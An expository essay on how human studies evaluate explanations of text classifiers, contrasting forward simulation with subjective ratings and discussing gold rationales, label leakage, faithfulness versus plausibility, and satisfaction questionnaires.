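# Forward simulation and subjective ratings as human evaluations of model explanations

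## Highlighted rationales and the two questions put to annotators

Forward simulation and subjective rating both use people to test whether an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is good. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. In subjective rating, the person also sees the output and scores the explanation. Researchers who work on text often use both methods on the same explanations, and the explanations that do best on one do not always do best on the other.

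In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a text positive or negative, on movie review excerpts and asked undergraduates to predict its output. One excerpt, which can illustrate how each test works, calls a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys doing what they do best", namely "being teenagers". Its true label (the one the dataset counts as correct) is positive, but its predicted label (the one the classifier gave) is negative. Much of the difficulty in evaluating explanations comes from cases like this, where the two labels differ.

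The test interface also listed five words from the excerpt with their weights. "Cynical" (−0.18), "they" (−0.12) and "teenagers" (−0.08) pushed towards negative, while "look" (0.15) and "best" (0.10) pushed towards positive. Adding the weights to a baseline of 0.54 gives 0.41, which is on the negative side because it is below 0.5.

A rationale is the set of words in an input marked as having most influenced the model's prediction. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which some method gives every word an importance score for the predicted label and the researcher highlights the top k per cent. With k at 20, the rationale for this fifteen-word excerpt is the three words that pushed the classifier hardest towards negative. One of them is "they". Few people would have picked it as a sign of a bad review, but the highlighting is supposed to show what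 influenced the classifier, and "they" apparently did.

Unlike the model's rationale, a gold rationale consists of the words a human annotator marked as justifying the true label. Someone justifying "positive" here would probably mark "serious" and "best", and perhaps "look". The model's rationale includes none of these words.

### Where the highlighted words come from

The weights in the example come from LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many copies of the text with words missing, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gives each word its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. This is the change in the model's expected output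 when the word is added to those already present, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. Anchor, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018), searches for a short if-then rule, a set of words whose presence almost guarantees the same prediction whatever the rest of the text contains. In the paper's example, "not" and "bad" together almost guarantee a positive label.

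One reason to test these methods is that they can highlight different words for the same prediction, and a reader cannot tell from the highlights alone which to trust.

### The same text, two questions

An alignment rating is a subjective rating of how well a rationale fits the predicted label. It can use the same setup as forward simulation, except that the researcher shows annotators the label instead of hiding it.

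| | Forward simulation | Alignment rating |
|---|---|---|
| What the annotator sees | The excerpt with "cynical", "they" and "teenagers" highlighted | The same highlighted excerpt, plus the model's label: negative |
| What the annotator answers | Which label did the model give, positive or negative? | How well do the highlighted words fit that label, say from 1 to 5? |
| What the researcher compares it with | The predicted label, negative | Nothing; the researcher averages the scores across raters |

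The bottom row matters most. In forward simulation, the correct answer is the label the model predicted. An annotator who answers "positive" because the reviewer liked the film has judged the review without simulating the model. This task-solving shortcut, working out the true label and ignoring the explanation, would still succeed on most inputs because most classifiers are right most of the time. Another problem is label leakage, where an explanation reveals the predicted label without conveying how the model works.

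The alignment rating has no answer key. One person may give these three words a 4 because "cynical" sounds negative, and another may give them a 2 because "they" and "teenagers" suggest no particular sentiment, and neither is mistaken. Raters usually answer on a Likert scale, a set of ordered points from, for example, "not at all" to "completely". To check whether the answers reflect more than personal taste, researchers often report Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much a group of raters agree beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. High agreement does not make a rating correct, since raters can share a misconception about the model.

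The wording of a rating question changes what people have to judge. Hase and Bansal used a seven-point scale and asked, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They told participants to score the explanation highly if it showed the reasons for a prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. This rating is also subjective, but it requires more than judging alignment. Anyone who knows English can judge whether "cynical" suits a negative label, but raters have no independent view of the classifier with which to check whether the word is the reason it produced that label.

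### Counting correct predictions

The basic score in forward simulation is simulation accuracy, the share of a person's predictions that match the model's output. *ConSim* (2025) divides the test into phases that work for both human and machine guessers. The guesser first receives a description of the task, then studies examples with the model's predictions and possibly explanations of them, and finally predicts the model's output on a separate set of inputs, where accuracy is measured.

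Accuracy alone says little about the explanations, because people can often guess a classifier's output from the bare text. The better figure is the simulation gain:

simulation gain = simulation accuracy with explanations − simulation accuracy without explanations

Suppose people correctly predict the output of one classifier on 60 of 100 excerpts without highlights and on 68 with them. For a second classifier, they are correct on 92 without highlights and 93 with them. With highlights, people predict the second classifier more accurately, but the highlights raised their accuracy by only one percentage point, compared with eight for the first. The gain can also be negative if the highlights mislead people who would have guessed correctly without them.

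Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use the same subtraction for explanations written in sentences, with trained models as the guessers. They define the measure with the predicted label as the target, but in their experiments they used the true label because the noise they added to their models often made the predictions impossible to simulate. The resulting score measures how much an explanation helps with the task itself, rather than how much it helps someone predict the model's output.

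### Where the tests come from

The term simulatability predates these experiments and once had a stricter meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described a model as transparent in this sense if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. Nobody can do that with a large neural network. Lipton added that a deep enough decision tree or a linear model with enough variables also fails this test, even though people tend to call such models interpretable.

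Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed forward simulation as one of several experiments with real people on simplified tasks. Participants only have to predict the model's output correctly with the help of an explanation, "regardless of the true output", rather than run the model themselves. Experiments on simplified tasks are cheaper than, say, measuring how well doctors diagnose patients with a model's help, and lay people can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a forerunner of the subjective rating, in which people see two explanations and choose the better one.

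It also includes counterfactual simulation, a term whose meaning has since changed. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the participant sees an input, its output and an explanation, and says what must change in the input for the model to produce some other output. Hase and Bansal found this hard to scale because every participant has to invent an edit, so they supplied the edit themselves. Their participants saw the excerpt about teenage boys, the label "negative" and the word weights, then predicted the classifier's label for a version in which "crass and deliberate" replaced "cynical and serious". A participant could reason that the most negative word had been replaced by another unkind one and that "serious" was not on the list, so the label would probably stay negative.

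The later version became the usual one, and both *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) define counterfactual simulation as predicting the model's behaviour on an altered input after seeing the original input, output and explanation.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge would be better off with no explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend than with a persuasive one unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

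Ribeiro and colleagues describe the opposite case in their LIME paper. They examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94 per cent of unseen messages right. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to "Atheism". The highlighted words are absurd as an argument about religion, but they were very informative about the classifier because they showed that it had picked up on message headers.

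Researchers can test faithfulness by deleting words, without asking anyone's opinion. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets with human-marked rationales, defines two such measures. Comprehensiveness is the model's probability for its predicted label on the full text minus its probability for that label after the rationale is removed. If "cynical", "they" and "teenagers" drove the negative label, removing them should lower the classifier's confidence, so a large drop is a good sign. Sufficiency is the full-text probability minus the probability on the rationale alone, so a small difference is a good sign.

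An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a person do something, such as predict the model's behavior or make a good decision. Neither usefulness nor faithfulness implies the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe the model's reasoning.

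The alignment rating belongs fairly clearly under plausibility. Forward simulation is harder to place, and researchers have put it under all three headings. Chan and colleagues treat it, like the rating, as a measure of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg mention it as one way to check whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model, which concerns faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe it as measuring an explanation's quality by its utility to the end user.

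### Why overlap with gold rationales is a poor substitute

Tests on people are slow and expensive, and researchers have to repeat them for every new model. Gold rationales seem to avoid this problem, because researchers can collect them once and then score any model's rationale by how many words it shares with them. DeYoung and colleagues offer several such scores, including token F1, which combines the share of the model's highlighted words that annotators also marked with the share of the annotators' words that the model's rationale includes. Another score divides the number of words two highlighted spans share by the total number they cover together, and counts a match if the result is above one half.

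The main problem is what annotators were asked to highlight, rather than how much they disagreed. DeYoung and colleagues report agreement beyond chance of about 0.71 for movie reviews, and between 0.62 and 0.85 across the six datasets where they measured it. But *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports that the instructions for one of the datasets told crowdworkers to highlight words that justify the ground-truth answer. The instructions could hardly have asked them to justify a model's predictions, because the model did not exist yet.

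For the excerpt about teenage boys, the gold rationale is "serious", "look" and "best". The LIME rationale, "cynical", "they" and "teenagers", shares no words with it and scores zero. A rationale identical to the gold one would get full marks, even though it would consist largely of evidence against the prediction it is supposed to explain. The classifier predicted negative, but according to LIME, "look" and "best" push towards positive, and "serious" is not among the words LIME lists.

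Hase and Bansal's text classifier was right on 80.93 per cent of its test excerpts, so for nearly one in five, a gold rationale would support a label the model did not give. Those are also the cases in which people are most likely to want an explanation. Greater accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The newsgroup classifier was right 94 per cent of the time, yet it used the word "Posting", which no annotator would have marked as a reason to call a message atheist.

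Chan and colleagues defend gold rationales as training material. They argue that if a model learns to predict the true label and highlight the matching words at the same time, the true label is an acceptable substitute for the predicted one. For evaluation, however, they call comparison with gold rationales noisy. They also put both questions to human annotators. The annotators did badly with the rationales of one method that had scored well on overlap, because its model had often predicted the wrong label.

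## What a correct prediction and a high rating can each show

Asking people directly avoids the main problem with gold rationales, but a person can predict a model's output correctly without learning anything from the explanation, and can rate an explanation highly even if it had little to do with the model's output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, attribute the first problem to the task-solving shortcut and label leakage.

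### Guessing the model's label by reading the text

Suppose an annotator takes the shortcut and just decides whether each review is positive or negative. Let p be the share of reviews the model gets right, and q the probability that the annotator finds the true label. With two labels, the annotator's answer matches the model's if both are right, which happens with probability pq. It also matches if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong label to choose. So:

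simulation accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In a study by Chan and colleagues, five annotators guessed the labels of 50 movie-review sentences without any highlights and were right 92 per cent of the time. One of the study's classifiers was right on about 94 per cent of its test sentences. Someone who never saw a highlight would therefore score about 87 per cent (0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.08) on a test of predicting this classifier's labels.

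If half the test items are model errors, the same annotator scores 0.50, which is chance. The formula gives 0.50 for any value of q when p is 0.5, so skill at reading reviews no longer raises the score. This is why Hase and Bansal balanced their test items by whether the model was right.

The formula assumes that annotators read equally well whether or not the model is right, which is probably false. A sarcastic review can fool both. If annotators find the true label for 95 per cent of the reviews the model gets right but only 70 per cent of those it gets wrong, the shortcut yields 62.5 per cent on a balanced test. So balancing weakens the shortcut without necessarily removing it, and researchers still need to measure how well people do without explanations. (With more than two labels the shortcut is a little weaker, since two wrong answers can differ.)

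Even after subtracting that baseline, a gain in simulation accuracy can come from understanding the reviews better rather than from understanding the model better. In the example with 87 per cent accuracy, if highlights let the annotators judge sentiment perfectly, so that q rose to 1, their simulation accuracy would rise to 94 per cent. That is a gain of seven points, more than half of the 13 available, yet the annotators would have no idea which reviews the classifier gets wrong.

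### When the highlights give the answer away

Now suppose the annotator does look at the highlights, and the highlighted word is "awful". They answer "negative" and are almost certainly right. But they have learned only that the classifier called this review negative. They don't know what it would do with "awfully good", or whether it would still predict negative if someone deleted the word. This is label leakage, and an annotator who saw only the word "awful" would probably do just as well.

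Some explanations reveal the model's output more directly. Hase and Bansal note that LIME's output includes the predicted probability, which makes forward simulation trivial if people see that output for the review they are being tested on. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) objects more generally that genuine and trivial explanations can both encode the model's output, so it is hard to tell good explanations from bad with a test that shows them alongside the question. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gives an extreme example, an "explanation" that merely names the predicted class. It beat every real explanation method in tests with anonymised labels and language models as the guessers.

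An explanation can leak a model's decision through something other than the meaning of its words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied select-predict models, in which one component selects words from the text (the highlights) and a second predicts the label from those words alone. They trained a separate network to guess such a model's decision from only the positions of the highlights. It guessed correctly 69 per cent of the time for a model that classified long movie reviews, against 50 per cent by chance, and 42 per cent of the time for one that sorted news into four topics, against 25 per cent by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the second component used the pattern of positions instead of the words, but nothing in the design prevents it. They call explanations that carry information in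 such unintuitive ways "Trojan explanations".

Whether leakage is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) treat explanation as communication. An explainer sends a few words from the text to a "layperson", either a human or a simple model, who must use them to recover the classifier's label. They measure how often the layperson succeeds and use this as a criterion of plausibility. By this standard, "awful" is a good explanation because that single word conveyed the classifier's decision.

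Treviso and Martins worry that training an explainer and a layperson together could produce a trivial code, such as one in which "the" means positive and "of" means negative. They therefore ban such common words from the messages and gradually reduce how often the explainer has access to the classifier's prediction, down to 20 per cent of the time.

Hase and colleagues also deny that leakage makes an explanation bad. They estimate that human-written explanations give away the answer about 85 per cent of the time on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97 per cent when the task is to say how two sentences are logically related. This is unsurprising, because a good reason for a conclusion usually reveals the conclusion. To account for leakage, they score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately and average the two results.

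When people correctly predict a text's label more often with highlights than without, the rationale has probably communicated the label. This result doesn't show whether they can now predict the model's output on other texts.

Highlights can be designed so that they cannot leak the answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. The class depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The highlighting marked that stretch but did not indicate which one it contained, so participants had to look at the curve and apply a rule they had worked out in training.

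Even there, some people predicted accurately without describing the rule correctly. In the group with fully correct highlights, 23 people predicted at least 16 of 20 curves correctly. Of these, 12 could describe the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have known more than they could put into words, since a wiggly line is hard to describe.

### What goes into a rating

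A rater already knows the model's label, so the rater doesn't have to guess it and the explanation can't leak it. But the rater's own opinion of the review can affect the rating. Someone who thinks the review is clearly positive will struggle to see how any of its words support "negative", and someone who thinks it is negative may accept almost any gloomy words as support.

In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model that well they wouldn't need the explanation. There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness to check the ratings against. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions and can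 lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

Jacovi and Goldberg's later paper gives an invented example of how a plausible rationale can mislead. A model wrongly labels the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the prediction to positive. However, the component that highlights words to explain the prediction has learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid citing a country as a reason to dislike a film, so it highlights "disappointed" instead.

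Nobody ran this example as an experiment, but it isn't hard to work out what annotators would probably do with each highlight:

| | "Disappointed" highlighted | "Iran" highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the word that drove the prediction? | No | Yes |
| Forward simulation | "Negative", which is correct | Probably "positive", which is wrong |
| Alignment rating for "negative" | High | Low |
| Prediction once "Hawaii" replaces "Iran" | "Negative", which is wrong | Probably "positive", which is correct |

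Forward simulation and the alignment rating both favour the misleading rationale, which identifies the wrong word as the one that mattered. Only counterfactual simulation, in the last row, favours the faithful rationale. So agreement between the first two measures is not evidence that a rationale is faithful.

The raters who give "Iran" a low score are also right, because they were asked how well the word supports a negative label, and it doesn't support it at all. The model relied on the word anyway, and the rationale correctly showed this. Such low ratings will be common when predictions are wrong, because the words that cause an error tend not to justify the model's answer. A researcher who ranks explanation methods by their average alignment rating will therefore penalise the faithful ones for the model's failings. Comparing methods on the same predictions doesn't help, since a method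 that hides the model's bad reason will still get a higher rating than one that shows it.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People want explanations for purposes such as learning from the model, checking it or working out what to blame for an error, not to be persuaded that the model is right. Persuasion is a goal of the explainer, and if the model is wrong, a rationale designed to persuade makes an innocent mistake more like a lie.

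This seems right about persuasion but too harsh on plausibility. A rationale of commas and stray pronouns could be perfectly faithful and still useless to most readers. Chan and colleagues want rationales to be both faithful and plausible, and their results suggest that the two goals needn't conflict. On movie-review sentences, they compared a system trained only for faithfulness, which scored words with a fixed formula, with one that learned to pick words and trained for both goals. The second system scored 85.8 out of 100 for matching gold rationales, against 48.1 for the first. It was also at least as faithful by their tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.319 against 0.292 and a sufficiency, where lower is better, of 0.167 against 0.171.

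*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) also reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness, for explanations written in sentences. GPT-4o rated plausibility, and the researchers measured faithfulness by intervening on the models' internal activations. The sample was small, and the correlation seems to come largely from larger models scoring higher on both measures. It therefore does not show whether the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is also the more faithful one, which a user would need to know.

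Plausibility is worth having in an explanation that has passed a separate test of faithfulness. It can't replace the test.

### How much depends on what people already know

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal account of the role of people's own knowledge in these evaluations. It distinguishes the rule that assigns true labels to inputs, the rule the model follows, and the model's errors, which are the inputs where the two rules disagree. Forward simulation measures how well a person understands the model's rule. The person also brings intuitions about the task, such as which English words are unkind.

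Their first theorem covers cases where the person can't see the model's prediction. An explanation computed from the model can then improve the person's understanding of what the model will do, whether or not they have intuitions about the task, because the explanation depends on the model and so provides information about its output that the input alone doesn't. The theorem concerns what a perfectly rational person could learn, and real people may learn less.

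The second theorem covers cases where the person does see the model's prediction. An explanation computed from the model alone then can't help them find the true label or spot the model's errors unless they use their own intuitions, for example to notice that the model relied on something irrelevant. Chen and colleagues assume that the model has already given its best prediction, so an explanation derived from it adds no information about the true label.

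They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted in texts the model labels as sports, the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with that category. But it learns nothing about what sports are or when the model is mistaken.

Chen and colleagues leave subjective ratings out of their analysis, but the alien helps show how these ratings differ from forward simulation. After enough examples, it could do well at forward simulation without any knowledge of the task. An alignment rating, however, consists largely of that knowledge. If someone asked the alien how well "basketball" supports the label "sports", it could report that the two often occur together, but it would have no opinion on whether one is a good reason for the other.

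People's knowledge can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of fakery. The word is a real clue in this dataset, because crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. Most people would still find the clue absurd, so an explanation that cites it would probably get a low rating even when the prediction was right.

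Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to guess whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers made up the prediction and the highlighted feature that participants saw. Among the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both, agreement with the prediction was 90.7 per cent when the highlighted feature fitted those beliefs. Agreement fell to 83.6 per cent when the predictions were the same but the highlighted feature was age, which didn't fit. There was no real model, so neither highlight could have been more faithful than the other, and the seven-point difference arose because one highlight matched what participants already believed.

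A second result is harder to trust. The paper reports that people agreed with the predictions 70.6 per cent of the time when the features were called "A" and "B", which kept them from relying on intuition, and 54.3 per cent of the time otherwise. But its appendix gives agreement rates below 50 per cent for every type of "A" and "B" item, and these can't average to 70.6 per cent.

### When the two measures should agree

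Forward simulation and alignment ratings should often agree despite these differences, and a simple model shows why. The model is only an illustration and is not based on data.

Suppose an annotator reads a highlighted text and forms an impression of how strongly the text and highlights together support each label. Let s, between 0 and 1, be the strength of support for the model's label. In forward simulation, the annotator picks that label with probability s. In the rating task, the annotator sees the label and gives a score of 1 + 4s. A method whose rationales average s = 0.8 then gets a simulation accuracy of 80 per cent and a mean rating of 4.2, while one that averages 0.6 gets 60 per cent and 3.4. The methods rank in the same order on both measures because both depend on the same impression.

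The agreement is less reliable if raters use the scale unevenly. Suppose method A's rationales always point weakly to the model's label, so that people guess correctly 65 per cent of the time and rate every rationale 4. Method B's rationales point strongly to the model's label on seven texts out of ten, where people guess correctly 99 per cent of the time and give a 5. On the other three, they point to the wrong label, and people guess correctly 5 per cent of the time and give a 1. Method B then has higher simulation accuracy than method A (71 per cent against 65) but a lower average rating (3.8 against 4.0).

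Ratings and predictions are less closely linked when researchers test people on texts other than the ones they saw explained. Raters still respond to the highlights in front of them, but people predicting the model's output see no highlights and must rely on what they learned about the model from earlier examples. A rationale can be very convincing about one review without teaching people anything that helps them predict the model's output on the next.

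Leakage can increase or reduce the agreement between simulation accuracy and ratings. When a word's meaning reveals the label, as with "awful", both measures rise, so some of their agreement may be due to leakage. A displayed probability or a code in the punctuation raises only simulation accuracy, because the rater already knows the label and, in the case of the code, sees only highlighted commas.

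Forward simulation can also suffer from ceiling effects. If people can predict 87 per cent of the model's outputs from the text alone, explanations can add at most 13 points. One annotator who judges 50 texts at that level has a standard error of about five points, so quite large differences between methods would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Ratings have no such baseline and could still spread across the whole scale.

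Finally, raters may respond to something other than how strongly the words point to a label, such as how tidy or detailed the explanation looks. This is more likely when they rate general quality than when they rate alignment. Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements, including whether they understood how the AI worked. The ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but at no more than 0.24 with how well the same people had predicted the AI. The heatmaps were equally polished in every group, even when some of the highlighting was in the wrong place. In the two groups with the least accurate highlighting, people predicted barely better than chance, yet about four in ten said they understood the AI.

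## Studies that ask people to rate explanations

Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment rated their own understanding. Researchers who work with highlighted text often ask whether the highlighted words support the label, and others ask how satisfied people are with an explanation. Ratings from studies that asked different questions aren't directly comparable.

### Do these words support the label?

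In an early study of this kind, Hutton, Liu and Martin (2012) asked people to judge whether word importance scores explained a classifier's behaviour. The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which treats each word as separate evidence for or against a category, so a word's importance can be taken directly from the model. According to Hase and Bansal, participants ranked the explanations rather than scoring them. With ranking, people don't have to decide what each score on a scale means, but one explanation must come first even if all of them are bad.

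According to Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, this study and a later one by Nguyen found that people saw explanations as less useful when the task was harder. If so, the ratings partly reflect the texts rather than the explanations.

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two neural networks that classified movie reviews and gave each sentence a weight. One learned its weights from the reviews' positive and negative labels alone, and the other also learned from sentences that annotators had marked as rationales. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a review's classification and two copies of the review, each with one network's three most heavily weighted sentences highlighted. They chose the copy whose highlighted sentences "best support the overall classification", or answered that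 the two were equal.

Across 166 reviews, the workers preferred the network trained on human rationales 43 per cent of the time and the other network 20 per cent of the time, and they rated the two equal in 36 per cent of cases. The other network tended to highlight sentences about the plot. For one negative review, its top sentence was about three men dealing drugs to raise money, while the top sentence from the network trained on rationales was a complaint that the jokes fell flat.

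Strout and colleagues also compared the sentences the second network had relied on with three picked at random. The workers preferred the network's sentences for 57 per cent of reviews and the random ones for 16 per cent, and rated the two equal for 27 per cent. The random sentences may have done this well because they often included evidence for the label. The reviews with human annotations had about 32 sentences each, of which annotators had marked about eight, so three random sentences would include at least one marked sentence 59 per cent of the time. An explanation can therefore support a label reasonably well without containing any information about the model.

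The workers only saw reviews that both networks had classified correctly, so any sentence that supported the predicted label also supported the true one. Strout and colleagues also looked at the reviews that both networks got wrong, but there were too few for a firm conclusion. The network trained on human rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while the other network highlighted more sentences that supported the correct label. Raters asked which sentences best supported the wrong classification would presumably have preferred the first network's highlights, but a user trying to catch errors might well prefer the second's. Strout and colleagues leave open which behaviour is better.

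In *WT5?!* (2020), raters answered a simpler question. They saw the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and said whether the explanation supported the label. Five people judged each of 100 examples per dataset, and an explanation counted as correct if most of them accepted it. When a model had extracted several passages, raters saw them one at a time, so they could reject a bad passage but could not notice a missing one, as the paper acknowledges. A model that extracted one obvious sentence and missed five other important ones would score very well.

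In *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024), raters scored rationales for 100 movie reviews on usefulness, completeness and fluency. Completeness measures whether the rationale leaves out relevant passages. Fluency is an odder criterion, because the words that drove a classifier may be scattered over a review, as "cynical", "they" and "teenagers" were in the excerpt about teenage boys, and a rationale that reports them accurately won't read smoothly. One of the older methods in the comparison got its highest average score for fluency (3.88) and its lowest for completeness (3.53).

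Hase and Bansal mention an image classification study with an even narrower scale, from "no explanation" to "concise explanation". Raters would have had trouble placing a long but accurate explanation on it. In Hase and Bansal's own study, ratings did not predict how much explanations helped people in counterfactual simulation.

### Satisfaction questionnaires

A single question can easily pick up one feature of an explanation and miss the rest, so psychologists usually ask several related questions and add up the answers. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) does this with its Explanation Satisfaction Scale. It defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. It distinguishes this from the goodness of an explanation, which independent researchers judge with a separate checklist and without having to use the system.

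The scale has eight statements, and people choose one of five levels of agreement for each. It is still in use, and the version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) begins, "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works." The other statements are about whether the explanations are satisfactory, detailed enough, complete and useful for the person's goals, and whether they show how to use the model, how accurate it is and when to trust it.

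Some of these statements fit highlighted text badly. For example, three highlighted words in one review can't show how accurate a classifier is, so an honest respondent would have to disagree with a statement that they do, however good the rationale was.

The original evidence for the scale's validity is thin, although Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid and researchers often describe it as validated. Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They converted the share who answered "essential" or "useful" to a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means that half gave one of those answers. The average scores for different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and the recommended minimum is 0.50. Hoffman and colleagues considered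 this reasonably high agreement.

They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement counted against the explanation. The eight remaining statements are all favourable, so a person who tends to agree with whatever they read will score as satisfied.

The second check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different statements rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. Hoffman and colleagues report 0.86. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports a lower but adequate 0.746 for a German translation. These values show that the statements measure something in common, which could be satisfaction with the explanation or a general liking for the system.

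The most relevant check was whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. Experts had written the good versions, and the researchers had written bad ones that were sparse and partly wrong. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference (1.5 standard deviations), but with so few people it was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The paper also reports an F statistic of 0.455, which can't produce the stated p-value of just under 0.08, though 4.55 would. The average of 42.75 is also above 40, the maximum for eight statements on a five-point scale, so the volunteers must have used a different version from the one now in circulation.

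Other questionnaires are not obviously better. The *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the System Causability Scale, a ten-statement alternative, has been tested in only one small pilot study, in medicine.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people are the best source on whether they find an explanation clear, whether they would accept it as a reason and which of two displays they prefer. A company could use ratings to choose between underlining and shading for its highlights, but not to find out whether the highlighted words are the ones that affected the model's output.

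### A questionnaire that correlates with performance

Silva and colleagues provide some of the better evidence in favour of ratings. They wrote their own questionnaire, partly because they thought Hoffman and colleagues' scale was unsuitable for untrained people. Respondents rate 30 statements, some favourable and some unfavourable, on a seven-point scale. The researchers reverse the answers to the unfavourable statements and add up all 30, so scores run from 30 to 210, with 120 as neutral.

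A factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, suggested three groups. Silva and colleagues interpret them as transparency, usability and simulatability, with alphas of 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81. Simulatability here differs from what forward simulation measures, because respondents only say whether they could "repeat the steps that the agent took" or follow its decision-making, and nobody checks whether they can.

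In the main experiment, 286 people answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary characters. A virtual agent gave them advice, which was wrong on five of the questions. Seven groups saw different forms of explanation, including relevance scores for features of the scenario, probabilities for each answer, and statements of what would have to change for another answer to be more likely. An eighth group saw no explanation. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand.

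People who gave higher ratings also answered more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.15 (p = 0.01). This counts in favour of ratings because it ties them to something other than opinion, but the link is weak. It explains about 2 per cent of the variation in ranks, and with 286 people the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.03 to 0.26. The ratings correlated much more strongly with trust in the agent, at 0.56.

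It is also unclear what produced the link. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so those who knew they had done well may have rated the explanations more highly. Performance here meant answering the questions correctly, not predicting the agent. The instructions told participants that a different agent advised them each time, so there was no single agent to predict.

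For a researcher choosing between explanation methods, the comparison between groups matters more than the correlation between individuals. Participants rated statements of what would have to change at 177 points on average and probability scores at 145, but Silva and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the groups.

The most surprising score, 158, came from the group that received no explanations. It is well above neutral, higher than the score for probabilities, and not far below the 167 for feature relevance, the form most like highlighted text. People in this group mostly agreed with favourable statements about explanations they had never received, perhaps because they took the agent's suggestion to be the explanation. A score of 158 in another study would therefore mean little without a comparison group that saw no explanation.

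In an exploratory analysis, Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of explanations correlated with how well they predicted the AI only in the group whose highlighting was fully correct. If this holds, ratings would be informative mainly when the researcher already knows that the explanations are right.

### What else raters respond to

People may misread a highlight even when its shade of red shows exactly how important the word was. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with words shaded in lighter or darker red. After each sentence they asked, "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?" There was no model, and the researchers had set the shades at random. Only the colour gave information about importance, so no other feature of a word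 should have affected the 7,500 answers.

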